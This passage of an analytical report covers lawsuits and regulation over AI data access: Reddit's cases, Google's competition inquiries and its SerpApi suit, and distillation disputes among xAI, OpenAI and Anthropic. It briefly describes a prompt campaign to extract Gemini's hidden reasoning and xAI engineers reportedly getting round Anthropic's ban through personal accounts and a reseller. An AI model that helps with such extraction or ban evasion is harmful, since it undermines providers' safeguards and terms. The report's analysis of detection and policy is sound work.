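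Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's complaint was really about copying, so federal copyright law overrode the state claims. Judge Trina Thompson rejected the argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. In her view, the claims concerned how and why Anthropic had accessed the site, the harm to Reddit's servers, Reddit's privacy promises to users, and false statements by Anthropic. At the hearing, Anthropic's own lawyer agreed that Reddit's user agreement allows bots but not scraping, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026).

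Thompson also wrote that the user agreement bound Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, and her order decides only which court hears the case. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". Meta lost to Bright Data over whether a site's terms bind a visitor who never logged in. By late September 2026 Anthropic had not had to answer the allegations on their merits.

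A distiller would use Anthropic's defence against the output clause in Anthropic's own terms of service. Henderson and Lemley had foreseen that a company that scrapes a lot might prefer such terms to be unenforceable, even its own. Thompson's reasoning, however, would help Anthropic against a distiller, because the output clause also limits the purpose for which a customer may use a service. Anthropic can also argue that its customers accepted its terms, while it never accepted Reddit's.

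### The suit against Perplexity and the scraping firms

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI company that answers questions using text from the web, in federal court in New York. It also sued SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which collect web data for sale. Reddit says these three firms took its posts from Google's search results rather than from its own site. Google shows extracts from posts in those results under its agreement with Reddit. It protects the results pages with SearchGuard, which tries to block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy only for people) and other tests. Reddit says SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity uses the tool to fill a database from which it writes its answers.

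Perplexity replied that buying scraped data is not in itself illegal, and mocked the "daisy chain" of steps between itself and any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, objected in a statement on PR Newswire (2026) that Reddit wanted to make money from what people had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith". Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) took a similar view.

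Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case go ahead in July 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises his reasons. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard cannot "control access" to pages that anyone can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also accepted that Reddit could have lost licence fees, because Perplexity had no reason to buy a licence while SerpApi's tool was available.

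He also gave weight to users' interests. The court thought that being able to delete their Reddit posts helped people write candidly about matters such as addiction or fertility, and the defendants had allegedly bypassed that protection. Protecting users is a better reason to refuse scrapers than lost fees, though it applies equally to a licensed buyer that fails to remove deleted posts.

Engelmayer dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law overrode them. Thompson had ruled in March that copyright law did not override the same two kinds of claim against Anthropic. The complaints differ, since Reddit accused Anthropic of breaking its site rules and making false statements, whereas Engelmayer thought the two claims before him were essentially about copying. Even so, a company that scrapes the web cannot be sure how a court will treat such a claim.

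The ruling means only that Reddit's allegations would be enough to support its claims if Reddit proves them. A California judge had dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google did not describe what its licences required. Perplexity has given up trying to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it, after Reddit raised the firm's past work for Reddit (Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*).

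### Why Reddit is adding a login

Together, Stein and Engelmayer gave website owners a strong reason to build barriers, because a company can ignore a robots.txt file without breaking the DMCA but may break the DMCA by getting past a CAPTCHA.

Reddit has gone further than a CAPTCHA. On 1 October 2026, MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported that Reddit would retire its RSS feeds, which let other programs follow new posts, in November and shut its old public API in March 2027. At the end of October, Huffman announced the login plan, which he said would deter scraping. Fischer's *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (2026) reported that the homepage will stay open to everyone.

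Huffman complained mainly about Google, which pays for Reddit's posts. He blamed its AI search features for a fall in visitors and said search engines had sent Reddit over a million fewer visits on average each week during October, according to Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026). He warned that daily visitors, then about 130 million, could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Reddit's shares dropped 18%.

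Google pays Reddit about $15 million a quarter for its licence, while Reddit earned $549 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2025. If AI summaries reduced that advertising revenue by 3%, Reddit would lose more than Google pays. A site can therefore lose money by licensing its archive if the buyer uses it in a way that keeps readers away. Insider Monkey reported in July that Reddit might give up the money to stop Google turning its discussions into answers.

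Requiring a login would give Reddit much the same control as a developer that sells access to a model. Visitors would have to open an account and accept Reddit's terms, and Reddit could track how many pages each account reads and close accounts that behave like crawlers.

| Question | Anthropic and Reddit | Perplexity, SerpApi and Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Was the material public or behind an account? | Public pages | Public extracts in Google's results, behind a test for bots |
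| Did the taker agree to terms or see a refusal? | Disputed: Reddit says its user agreement bound Anthropic | SearchGuard refuses bots |
| Was expression or behaviour copied? | Anthropic copied posts to train Claude, according to Reddit | The companies copied extracts to supply Perplexity's answers, according to Reddit |
| Does the result compete with its source? | Partly, since people can ask Claude questions they once took to Reddit | More directly, since Perplexity answers with Reddit's own material |
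| Who can enforce a refusal? | Reddit, by suing under state law and, in future, by closing accounts | Google, by blocking bots, and Reddit, by suing under the DMCA |

### Did the early crawlers get an advantage?

If refusals apply only to future crawling, companies that crawled before 2023 kept the data they had, while newcomers must pay for it or go without. The law has done little to change this. Even the court that approved Anthropic's book settlement did not order the company to delete any models.

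A new AI company can still download much of the old web for free, without asking any website for permission. Common Crawl has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. RefinedWeb uses crawls up to February 2023, and Dolma, which holds about three trillion tokens, uses crawls up to June 2023 and also includes an archive of Reddit posts. Anthropic used more than 10 trillion tokens for Opus 5, so the free sets don't match a leading developer's collection, but they include much of what was on the web before sites began restricting access.

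Longpre and colleagues also found that the refusals tended to favour lesser-known developers. Site owners barred OpenAI most often and often left Cohere and Meta off their lists, probably because they did not know the names of those companies' crawlers. An unknown start-up would have been missing from almost all the lists. This advantage is shrinking because many owners have got tired of listing crawlers and now bar all of them with an asterisk. Sites that require a login also shut out unknown start-ups.

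Recent text is a bigger problem for newcomers. Archives from 2023 have nothing about later events, and the news sites and forums that report and discuss those events were among the fastest to restrict access. Established developers face the same refusals but can afford licences. Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement would pay for 25 years of Google's Reddit licence. The Justice Department had a point in warning that licensing might leave training to the largest companies, although it was arguing in support of OpenAI, which already has a Reddit licence.

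Reddit is clearly willing to license its data to more developers, since it has already sold to at least two that compete with each other and wants damages from Perplexity for not buying a licence. But Reddit chooses its customers and its prices, and few newcomers could afford a licence that costs $60 million a year. Its existing agreements will survive the closure of the old API.

Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, is cheaper. It works for mathematics problems, but it can't give a start-up a first-hand account of a new medicine's side effects unless somebody has already written one. Because of the leading American developers' output clauses, a newcomer also has to generate the data with models on more permissive terms, such as DeepSeek's or Llama 3.1.

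The early crawlers' main advantage is money. They trained on free data, built products that people pay for, and can now buy data that later rivals cannot afford. Free archives narrow the gap for old text, and permissively licensed models narrow it for skills such as mathematics and coding, but neither helps much with recent news and conversation.

### What archives and academics have lost

Website owners often bar archives to stop AI companies from taking pages through them. By April 2024, the largest sites in C4 had barred Common Crawl, a non-profit, as often as they had barred Anthropic. Researchers in many fields have reportedly cited Common Crawl's archive in more than 10,000 articles. Some sites' terms allow only non-commercial use, but their robots.txt files block every crawler, which shuts out academics the sites may not have meant to exclude.

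Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that academics had used for years to study online communities, lost access to Reddit's API in 2023. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's crawler to its homepage, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine. Historians looking for deleted discussions have lost as much access as developers looking for training data, and they have no budget for a licence.

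Longpre and colleagues depended on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for their audit, and gaps in its records left some of their measurements uneven. The audit will become harder to repeat as more sites bar the Internet Archive.

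## Google: search results, YouTube and the European competition inquiry

Google owns the most widely used search engine, the video site YouTube and the Gemini models. It can train Gemini on videos that YouTube's rules keep from other developers, and it writes AI answers from pages that publishers let it crawl for search. In December 2025, Google sued a small company for copying its search results, and two months later it complained that someone had tried to extract Gemini's reasoning.

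An accusation of inconsistency can embarrass a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. Google also faces competition regulators, who can fine it and order it to share what it holds.

### What Google can use and what its rivals can use

Google's crawler collects web pages for its search index. Google also uses those pages for AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary links, and for AI Mode, a chatbot-like search tab. Publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini's training by blocking "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, which works worldwide, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026). Blocking it does not keep pages out of AI Overviews. Until June 2026, a publisher could do that only with settings that also removed the preview text under the page's ordinary link, or by leaving Google Search altogether.

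Few publishers could accept either. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, site owners refused Google's AI training far more often than they refused its search crawler. A publisher may lose most of its readers by blocking Google's search crawler, but few by blocking OpenAI's training crawler.

The terms for YouTube are more one-sided. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it without payment for several purposes, including training generative AI. YouTube's policies bar other developers from training on the same videos. OpenAI reportedly transcribed YouTube videos anyway, taking a legal risk that Google does not face because every uploader gives it a licence.

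### The Commission's inquiry

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into both practices under EU competition law. It suspects that Google has used publishers' articles in its AI answers without appropriate payment, and that publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search. It has a similar concern about Google training Gemini on YouTube videos. It is also investigating whether Google put rival developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to this material.

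The legal basis is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A company is dominant when it is strong enough to act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. Dominance is legal, but imposing unfair terms on people who have no alternative, or favouring one's own services, can be an abuse. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for promoting its own shopping service above competitors in search results.

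The Commission's two concerns point to different remedies. Creators want payment or the right to refuse, while a rival developer wants the same access as Google. If the Commission opened YouTube to every developer, more companies would train on creators' videos without paying them. If it gave creators a real choice, rivals could bid against Google for licences, but those with little money would still lack access.

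Google replied that the complaint risked stifling innovation in a market "more competitive than ever", and promised to keep working with the news and creative industries, according to GMT8 Press' *EU Opens Antitrust Probe into Google's Use of Online Content for AI*. The market for AI models is competitive, but the Commission's case starts from Google's power in search and video. Google's best reply on search is that its hold is weaker than it looks, because people now ask ChatGPT questions they used to type into a search box.

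### Does the opt-out give publishers a choice?

In June 2026 Google announced that publishers everywhere could opt out of its AI search features without affecting their ordinary rankings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire due back by 28 August. The Commission asked whether they planned to opt out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google's decision in May to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode.

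Stanciuc attributes the difficulty to users increasingly seeing the AI answer first. A publisher that opts out keeps its position in the search results, but fewer people reach them.

Suppose twenty newspapers report that a minister has resigned, and one opts out. Google can still write its summary from the other nineteen, because nobody owns the fact. The newspaper that opted out loses its link in the summary, and its ordinary link still appears below an answer that satisfies many readers. Opting out would help a newspaper only if most of the others did too, and each of them has the same reason to wait. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, at least until others repeat it.

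Google launched the AI features in France on 22 July 2026. French daily newspapers complained to their national competition authority in August, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). On 29 October, five associations representing magazines, trade titles, independent news sites and digital marketing businesses complained to the European Commission, the latest step in its inquiry. They object that Google uses publishers' work to replace visits to their sites "without any transparency or effective control being given to them" (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026).

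The associations did not publish the complaint, and their statement gives no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot judge how much French publishers have lost. The associations had good reason to complain to the Commission. Once it opens a case, national authorities can no longer apply EU competition rules to the same practices. The Commission has no deadline for finishing the case, and it can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

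A separate European decision in July fined Google €460 million for how it treats nine of its own services in search. The decision did not cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), so the December inquiry remains the main European test of Google's AI answers.

### What Britain has ordered

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, acted faster because it did not have to prove an abuse. It had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to write rules for the company. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. Google announced its worldwide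 opt-out the same day.

The CMA's binding *Publisher CR Notice* also forbids Google from penalising publishers who opt out, for example by "downranking their Search Content". This protection applies to general search outside the AI features, so it doesn't make up for the visibility a publisher loses by leaving AI answers. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) makes Google rank results by objective criteria. This rule also covers the AI features, but only publishers that stay in those features benefit from that.

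Controls for individual pages will take longer. Google told the regulator that it could build them but would need nine months, PPC Land reported. These controls would let a newspaper keep its exclusive reports out of AI answers while leaving in stories that other outlets also have.

The CMA expects the new controls to give publishers more bargaining power when they negotiate payment from Google. In the example of the minister's resignation, though, the controls would not give any single newspaper much to bargain with. The UK rules also do little for rival search engines. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argued in *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026), written while the CMA was still consulting, that the proposals would do little to make critical data available to competitors.

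### Sharing search data

In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he ordered it to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, and to supply them with search results. He declined to make Google let publishers opt out of having their content used for its AI. Google has appealed.

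The European order is based on the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large platforms without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse each time. One duty is to share search data with rival search engines on fair terms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, began selling a dataset in March 2024 but included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Commission rejected that method in a decision of 16 July 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

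| | Alphabet's programme | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Age and detail | Quarterly files, on average 4.5 months old on arrival | Fresher data, with daily records |
| Searcher's location | Country | Small region |
| Length of access | Three years at most | Five years |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on Google's costs |
| AI chatbots | Alphabet wanted to exclude them | Included |

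The threshold removed more than 90% of distinct queries, and those are the ones a rival needs most. Any search engine can work out what people want when they type "weather Paris", so a rival learns much more from seeing which result people chose after an unusual question about a boiler part. Google's privacy concern is fair, because unusual queries are also the most likely to identify someone. The Commission addressed it with contracts and audits that control who sees the data and how they use it.

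The decision did not find that Alphabet had broken the law. On the same day, the Commission also ordered Google to open its Android phone software to rival AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). Neither order gives rival developers access to YouTube videos or publishers' articles.

### The suit against SerpApi

In California, Google is trying to stop SerpApi, one of the scraping firms that Reddit is suing, from taking its search results. SerpApi has about 42 employees and revenue of a few million dollars a year, and its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity. Google's search business took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

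SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025, sends unfamiliar visitors a small program that requests information about their browser. An ordinary browser responds without the user noticing. Google says SerpApi solves this test once and passes the resulting permission to many other machines, producing hundreds of millions of fake searches a day.

Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025 under the DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls, which Reddit had also sued under two months earlier. It accused SerpApi of getting past SearchGuard and of providing a service that does so. It did not sue for copyright infringement, since other people wrote most of what Google displays. The DMCA allows $200 to $2,500 for each violation. SerpApi calculated that the minimum, applied to Google's count of violations, would come to $7.06 trillion.

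Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) sets out two reasons:

- **Copyrighted work.** Google had described its results as publicly available information, often accompanied by a Knowledge Panel (an information box) that "may contain some copyrighted content". Where a page contains nothing that copyright protects, SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work. The judge dismissed this part for good.
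- **The owner's authority.** The DMCA protects a barrier only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Google licenses some of the images in Knowledge Panels, but it gave no facts to show that their owners had authorised SearchGuard. The judge let Google try again on this point.

Google refiled on 10 August and named four sources of permission: its Reddit licence, two unnamed content partners and its own privacy policy. On 9 November the judge rejected all four. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the judge gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint once more, and that the case would end permanently if it did not. She accepted that disguising bots as people counts as circumvention and that Google was entitled to sue, and she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

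Judge Engelmayer had let Reddit's claims over the same barrier go ahead in July, partly because he found it plausible that some extracts from Reddit posts were creative enough for copyright, according to Loeb & Loeb. Reddit could point to particular posts, whereas Google sought to protect its results pages as a whole. This suggests that the companies whose material appears in the results have a better claim against SerpApi than Google does.

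The lawsuit is awkward for Google because, to satisfy the judge, it has to show that its results pages contain plenty of other people's copyrighted work, which is what publishers say in their complaints about AI Overviews. Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the American non-profit Public Knowledge, said Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". SerpApi (2026) called Google "the largest scraper in the world", and Stan (2026) warned in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi* that refiling could expose Google's own scraping.

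Google's crawler identifies itself, and sites can block it, while SerpApi hides its identity from a company that has told it to stop. Mike Masnick of Techdirt opposes the lawsuit but still called SerpApi's behaviour "sketchy", as Novaknown notes. But SerpApi's customers cannot easily buy the same thing from Google. Google's Custom Search API allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer accepts new customers and will close on 1 January 2027. Only approved partners may use Google's full-web search API. Customers pay SerpApi $9 to $25 per thousand searches, compared with Google's $5, because Google will not sell them the volume they need.

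### The prompts sent to Gemini

Google complained about distillation in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic. Its threat intelligence team described a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to make it write out the reasoning that Google normally hides. Google said it had noticed the campaign in progress and protected the reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

The campaign was small compared with those Anthropic later alleged, most of which involved millions of exchanges. Google did not estimate what the operators learned, and outsiders cannot tell without its records whether the operators were a competitor, a university group or someone else.

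Google described distillation of this kind as theft of intellectual property. That description is easier to defend for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers, which Google does not claim to own in its API terms. Google also shows Gemini's text in AI Overviews at the top of public results pages, where anyone can read it without an account.

| Question | Google and publishers | Google and YouTube creators | SerpApi and Google | The campaign against Gemini |
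|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the material public or behind an account? | Mostly public pages | Public to watch | Public results, behind a test for bots | Hidden reasoning, behind Google's service |
| Did the taker agree to terms or see a refusal? | Until June 2026 publishers could not refuse AI answers without losing out in ordinary search | Creators had to accept terms that allow training | SearchGuard refuses bots | Google's terms forbid training competing models |
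| Was expression or behaviour copied? | Google copies articles, then summarises them | Google trains on whole videos | SerpApi copies links, extracts and images | The operators wanted to learn how Gemini reasons |
| Does the result compete with its source? | Yes, when a reader stops at the summary | Possibly, if viewers turn to AI-made videos | Partly, since Perplexity uses the results to answer questions | Unknown, because Google did not name the operators |
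| Who can enforce a refusal? | Regulators, and since June 2026 publishers through the opt-out | Regulators; a creator can only leave YouTube | Google, by blocking bots; the court has dismissed its suit twice | Google, by blocking requests as they arrive |

### Why dominance matters

Competition law would not stop a small video site from training its own model on users' uploads and forbidding everyone else to do so, even if its terms were identical to YouTube's. This is because creators who disliked the terms could move to another site, and a rival developer could find similar videos elsewhere.

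A creator who leaves YouTube loses most of their audience, and a rival developer cannot find a comparable archive, so the Commission may treat the same terms as an abuse when Google imposes them. YouTube's videos belong mostly to the people who uploaded them, which means Google is restricting access to other people's work. Google would have a stronger answer if it had made the videos, because courts are reluctant to make even a dominant company share what it has built. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's highest court held that a leading Austrian newspaper group did not have to deliver a smaller paper through its home-delivery network, because the rival had other ways to reach readers.

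OpenAI and Anthropic also train on other people's material while barring rivals from training on their models' answers, but neither has a hold on its market comparable to Google's in search. A newcomer who objects to one company's output clause can buy answers from another. Each developer is the only seller of its own model's answers, but competition authorities seldom treat a single company's product as a market of its own. To find that Gemini's output clause abuses Google's dominance in search, the Commission would need to connect the two, perhaps by showing that Gemini got its lead from material that rivals could not use.

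Even when no company is dominant, several companies' output clauses can together leave a newcomer in much the same position as one dominant company's would. EU law has two ways to approach this. One is for authorities to find that the companies are dominant together, but they have to show that the companies act as one in the market, and developers that constantly undercut and outdo each other hardly fit that description.

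The other route is Article 101, which covers agreements that restrict competition, including those between a seller and its business customers. In *Delimitis v. Henninger Bräu* (1991), a case about a contract tying a German pub to one brewery's beer, the EU's highest court held that judges must consider the combined effect of many similar contracts. One brewery's contracts might be harmless, but if most pubs had signed similar ones, a new brewery would have few places to sell. A newcomer could make the same argument about output clauses. It would have to show that the clauses together close off the market and that the developer it was suing contributed significantly to this. DeepSeek's permissive terms make it hard to prove that the market is closed, as long as its models are good enough to learn from.

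## How American developers treat one another: xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 April 2026 Elon Musk testified in a federal court in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI, left in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. An OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil one another, and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, according to TechRound, which drew on reports by the *New York Times* and Reuters.

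Musk's testimony is stronger evidence than anything the developers have published about Chinese companies, because it came under oath from the head of the company that did the distilling. But it is vague, since "partly" could mean a few thousand training examples or a large share of the training data. Musk added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. That is a smaller admission, because checking a model's answers against a rival's, unlike training on them, does not change the model.

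Musk had an obvious interest in saying that everybody distills competitors' models, but Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also called the practice common, though less and less accepted. The tolerance Toner described, however, covers researchers who are not building a commercial rival, and Grok competes directly with ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI did about it

The jury decided on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. His suit was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict settled nothing about distillation.

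OpenAI responded in August by announcing that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a program in which people write software with help from several developers' models. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which by then owned both xAI and X, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, given its experience of "Elon Musk's companies violating contracts".

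In cutting off Cursor, OpenAI cited Musk's testimony about xAI and an earlier breach by X. It did not explain what X had done, as 鲍 noted in *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*, an article for Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so the loss to SpaceX was small. The cutoff also hurts programmers who had distilled nothing and preferred OpenAI's models.

xAI and OpenAI have also fought in court over secrets, but there xAI was the accuser. It claimed that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets through Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Toner told the Senate that such secrets often amount to a few sentences and move between companies in the heads of researchers who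 change jobs. A company that distils its rival gets only the answers, and usually has to deduce the rest.

### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in breach of its terms. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build "a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model (Crouse, *Claude API Controversy*, 2025).

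OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic did not accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's answers. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, called Anthropic's decision to block access disappointing and said that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and helped to improve safety. She added that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

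The two companies were partly talking about different uses of Claude. Anthropic's clause is broad enough to forbid a rival from writing its software with Claude Code. But Anthropic accepted that rivals could compare Claude's answers with those of their own models, and said it would continue to provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. Anthropic therefore decides whether the exception applies, even to a company with which it had run joint safety tests that same summer.

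### Windsurf and xAI

Two months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn most of its models from Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company, which it never did. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited a shortage of computing power but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

xAI's turn came in January 2026, when its staff found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, which was still independent. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told them that Cursor had described this as a new policy towards all of Anthropic's "major competitors", VentureBeat reported. Wu expected productivity to suffer but thought the loss would push xAI to build its own coding models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*.

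xAI had also trained a coding model directly on Claude's answers for months, according to *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*, Kay's later investigation for The Information, as summarised in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. After the January ban, xAI's engineers reportedly carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. Anthropic had complained of much the same conduct by Chinese companies, which reached Claude through resellers after it had refused to serve them. The reports on xAI don't give the number of accounts or exchanges, so nobody outside the companies can compare the scale.

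Anthropic named the Chinese companies, published figures and pressed Washington to act, but it did business with xAI. In May 2026 it rented Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres, and by June it had booked capacity in the larger Colossus 2, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* found this ironic, since xAI builds a direct rival to Claude and Anthropic had banned xAI's developers in January. Earlier in the year Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil".

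Within hours of OpenAI's announcement about Cursor, Anthropic said it would add computing power to support Claude there, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Anthropic had dropped Windsurf because a rival might buy it, yet it expanded its service to Cursor after a rival had bought that company. The analyst firm IDC (2026) thought a plausible explanation was Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computers, which might outweigh any worry about competition from Cursor and Grok. IDC's explanation is an inference. Anthropic could also supply Cursor's customers while still refusing xAI's own engineers.

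### Sharing the signs of distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with Google against foreign distillers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members, but xAI is not, and neither is any start-up.

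Pooling information helps developers because a distiller can split its requests among several of them and look like a modest customer to each. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two developers can compare codes to learn whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

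The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* defines authorised distillation as distillation inside one company or under a permissive licence. It attributes adversarial distillation to "malicious actors" and stresses the loss of safety measures. It concedes that every method it lists also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. An American competitor that distils a model to build a better chatbot fits neither category well.

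### Why antitrust law matters

A company can normally refuse a customer, but competitors that agree to refuse the same one may be taking part in a group boycott, which American antitrust law treats much more severely. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court suggested that judges should condemn a boycott without a full inquiry into its effects mainly when the companies have market power or control something rivals need to compete.

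If Anthropic tells OpenAI that 500 accounts on one network have been sending identical requests for reasoning traces, OpenAI can check its own records and decide for itself what to do. If the two companies instead agree that neither will sell to the firm behind the accounts, they have jointly decided who may buy from them. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because a warning from a competitor will often lead to a ban. A start-up that one developer has flagged by mistake could lose access to all of them without learning why.

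Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made member companies cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillers, and that they had not yet talked about ways to stop them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes him and attributes this caution to legal uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and either agency can take months to give an opinion.

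Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2015, when it protected companies that share information about cyberattacks. A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would do the same for certain AI risks. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Supporters who helped to shape the bill wrote the Just Security article that describes abuse as highly unlikely.

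The bill covers distillation only by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and only where it poses a significant threat to national security. Developers that jointly refused xAI or an American start-up could not rely on that protection. This limit is sensible because it lets the companies act on the security argument without letting them defend their market together.

Antitrust officials and specialists are wary of the developers' wider request for permission to slow AI development jointly. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the developers' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official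 guidance would help. One said industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Existing law probably permits some exchange of account data, which is a much milder step than agreeing to slow development. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But official guidance would not stop private lawsuits. Users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

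### Brockman's technical answer

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that the public was right to care about distillation but that solving it was "ultimately" a technical question. Semafor reported that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

A developer that protects its own servers needs no agreement with its competitors, and it can apply the same test to customers from every country. But a detector can only examine requests, which may not reveal whether a customer has the purpose that the contract forbids. OpenAI's comparison of Claude with its own models would probably have looked suspicious under the first of the three signs, since comparing models usually involves scoring their answers. An xAI engineer who asks for working code from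 a personal account looks like any other programmer. Toner also warned that tighter controls are likely to block legitimate customers.

Brockman's view is in some tension with OpenAI's requests to Washington. If better detection were enough, OpenAI would need less help from the government. A developer may still want both, because it can close accounts but cannot penalise a company in Beijing.

### Comparing the reasons with the conduct

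| Question | xAI and OpenAI's models | xAI and Claude | OpenAI and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
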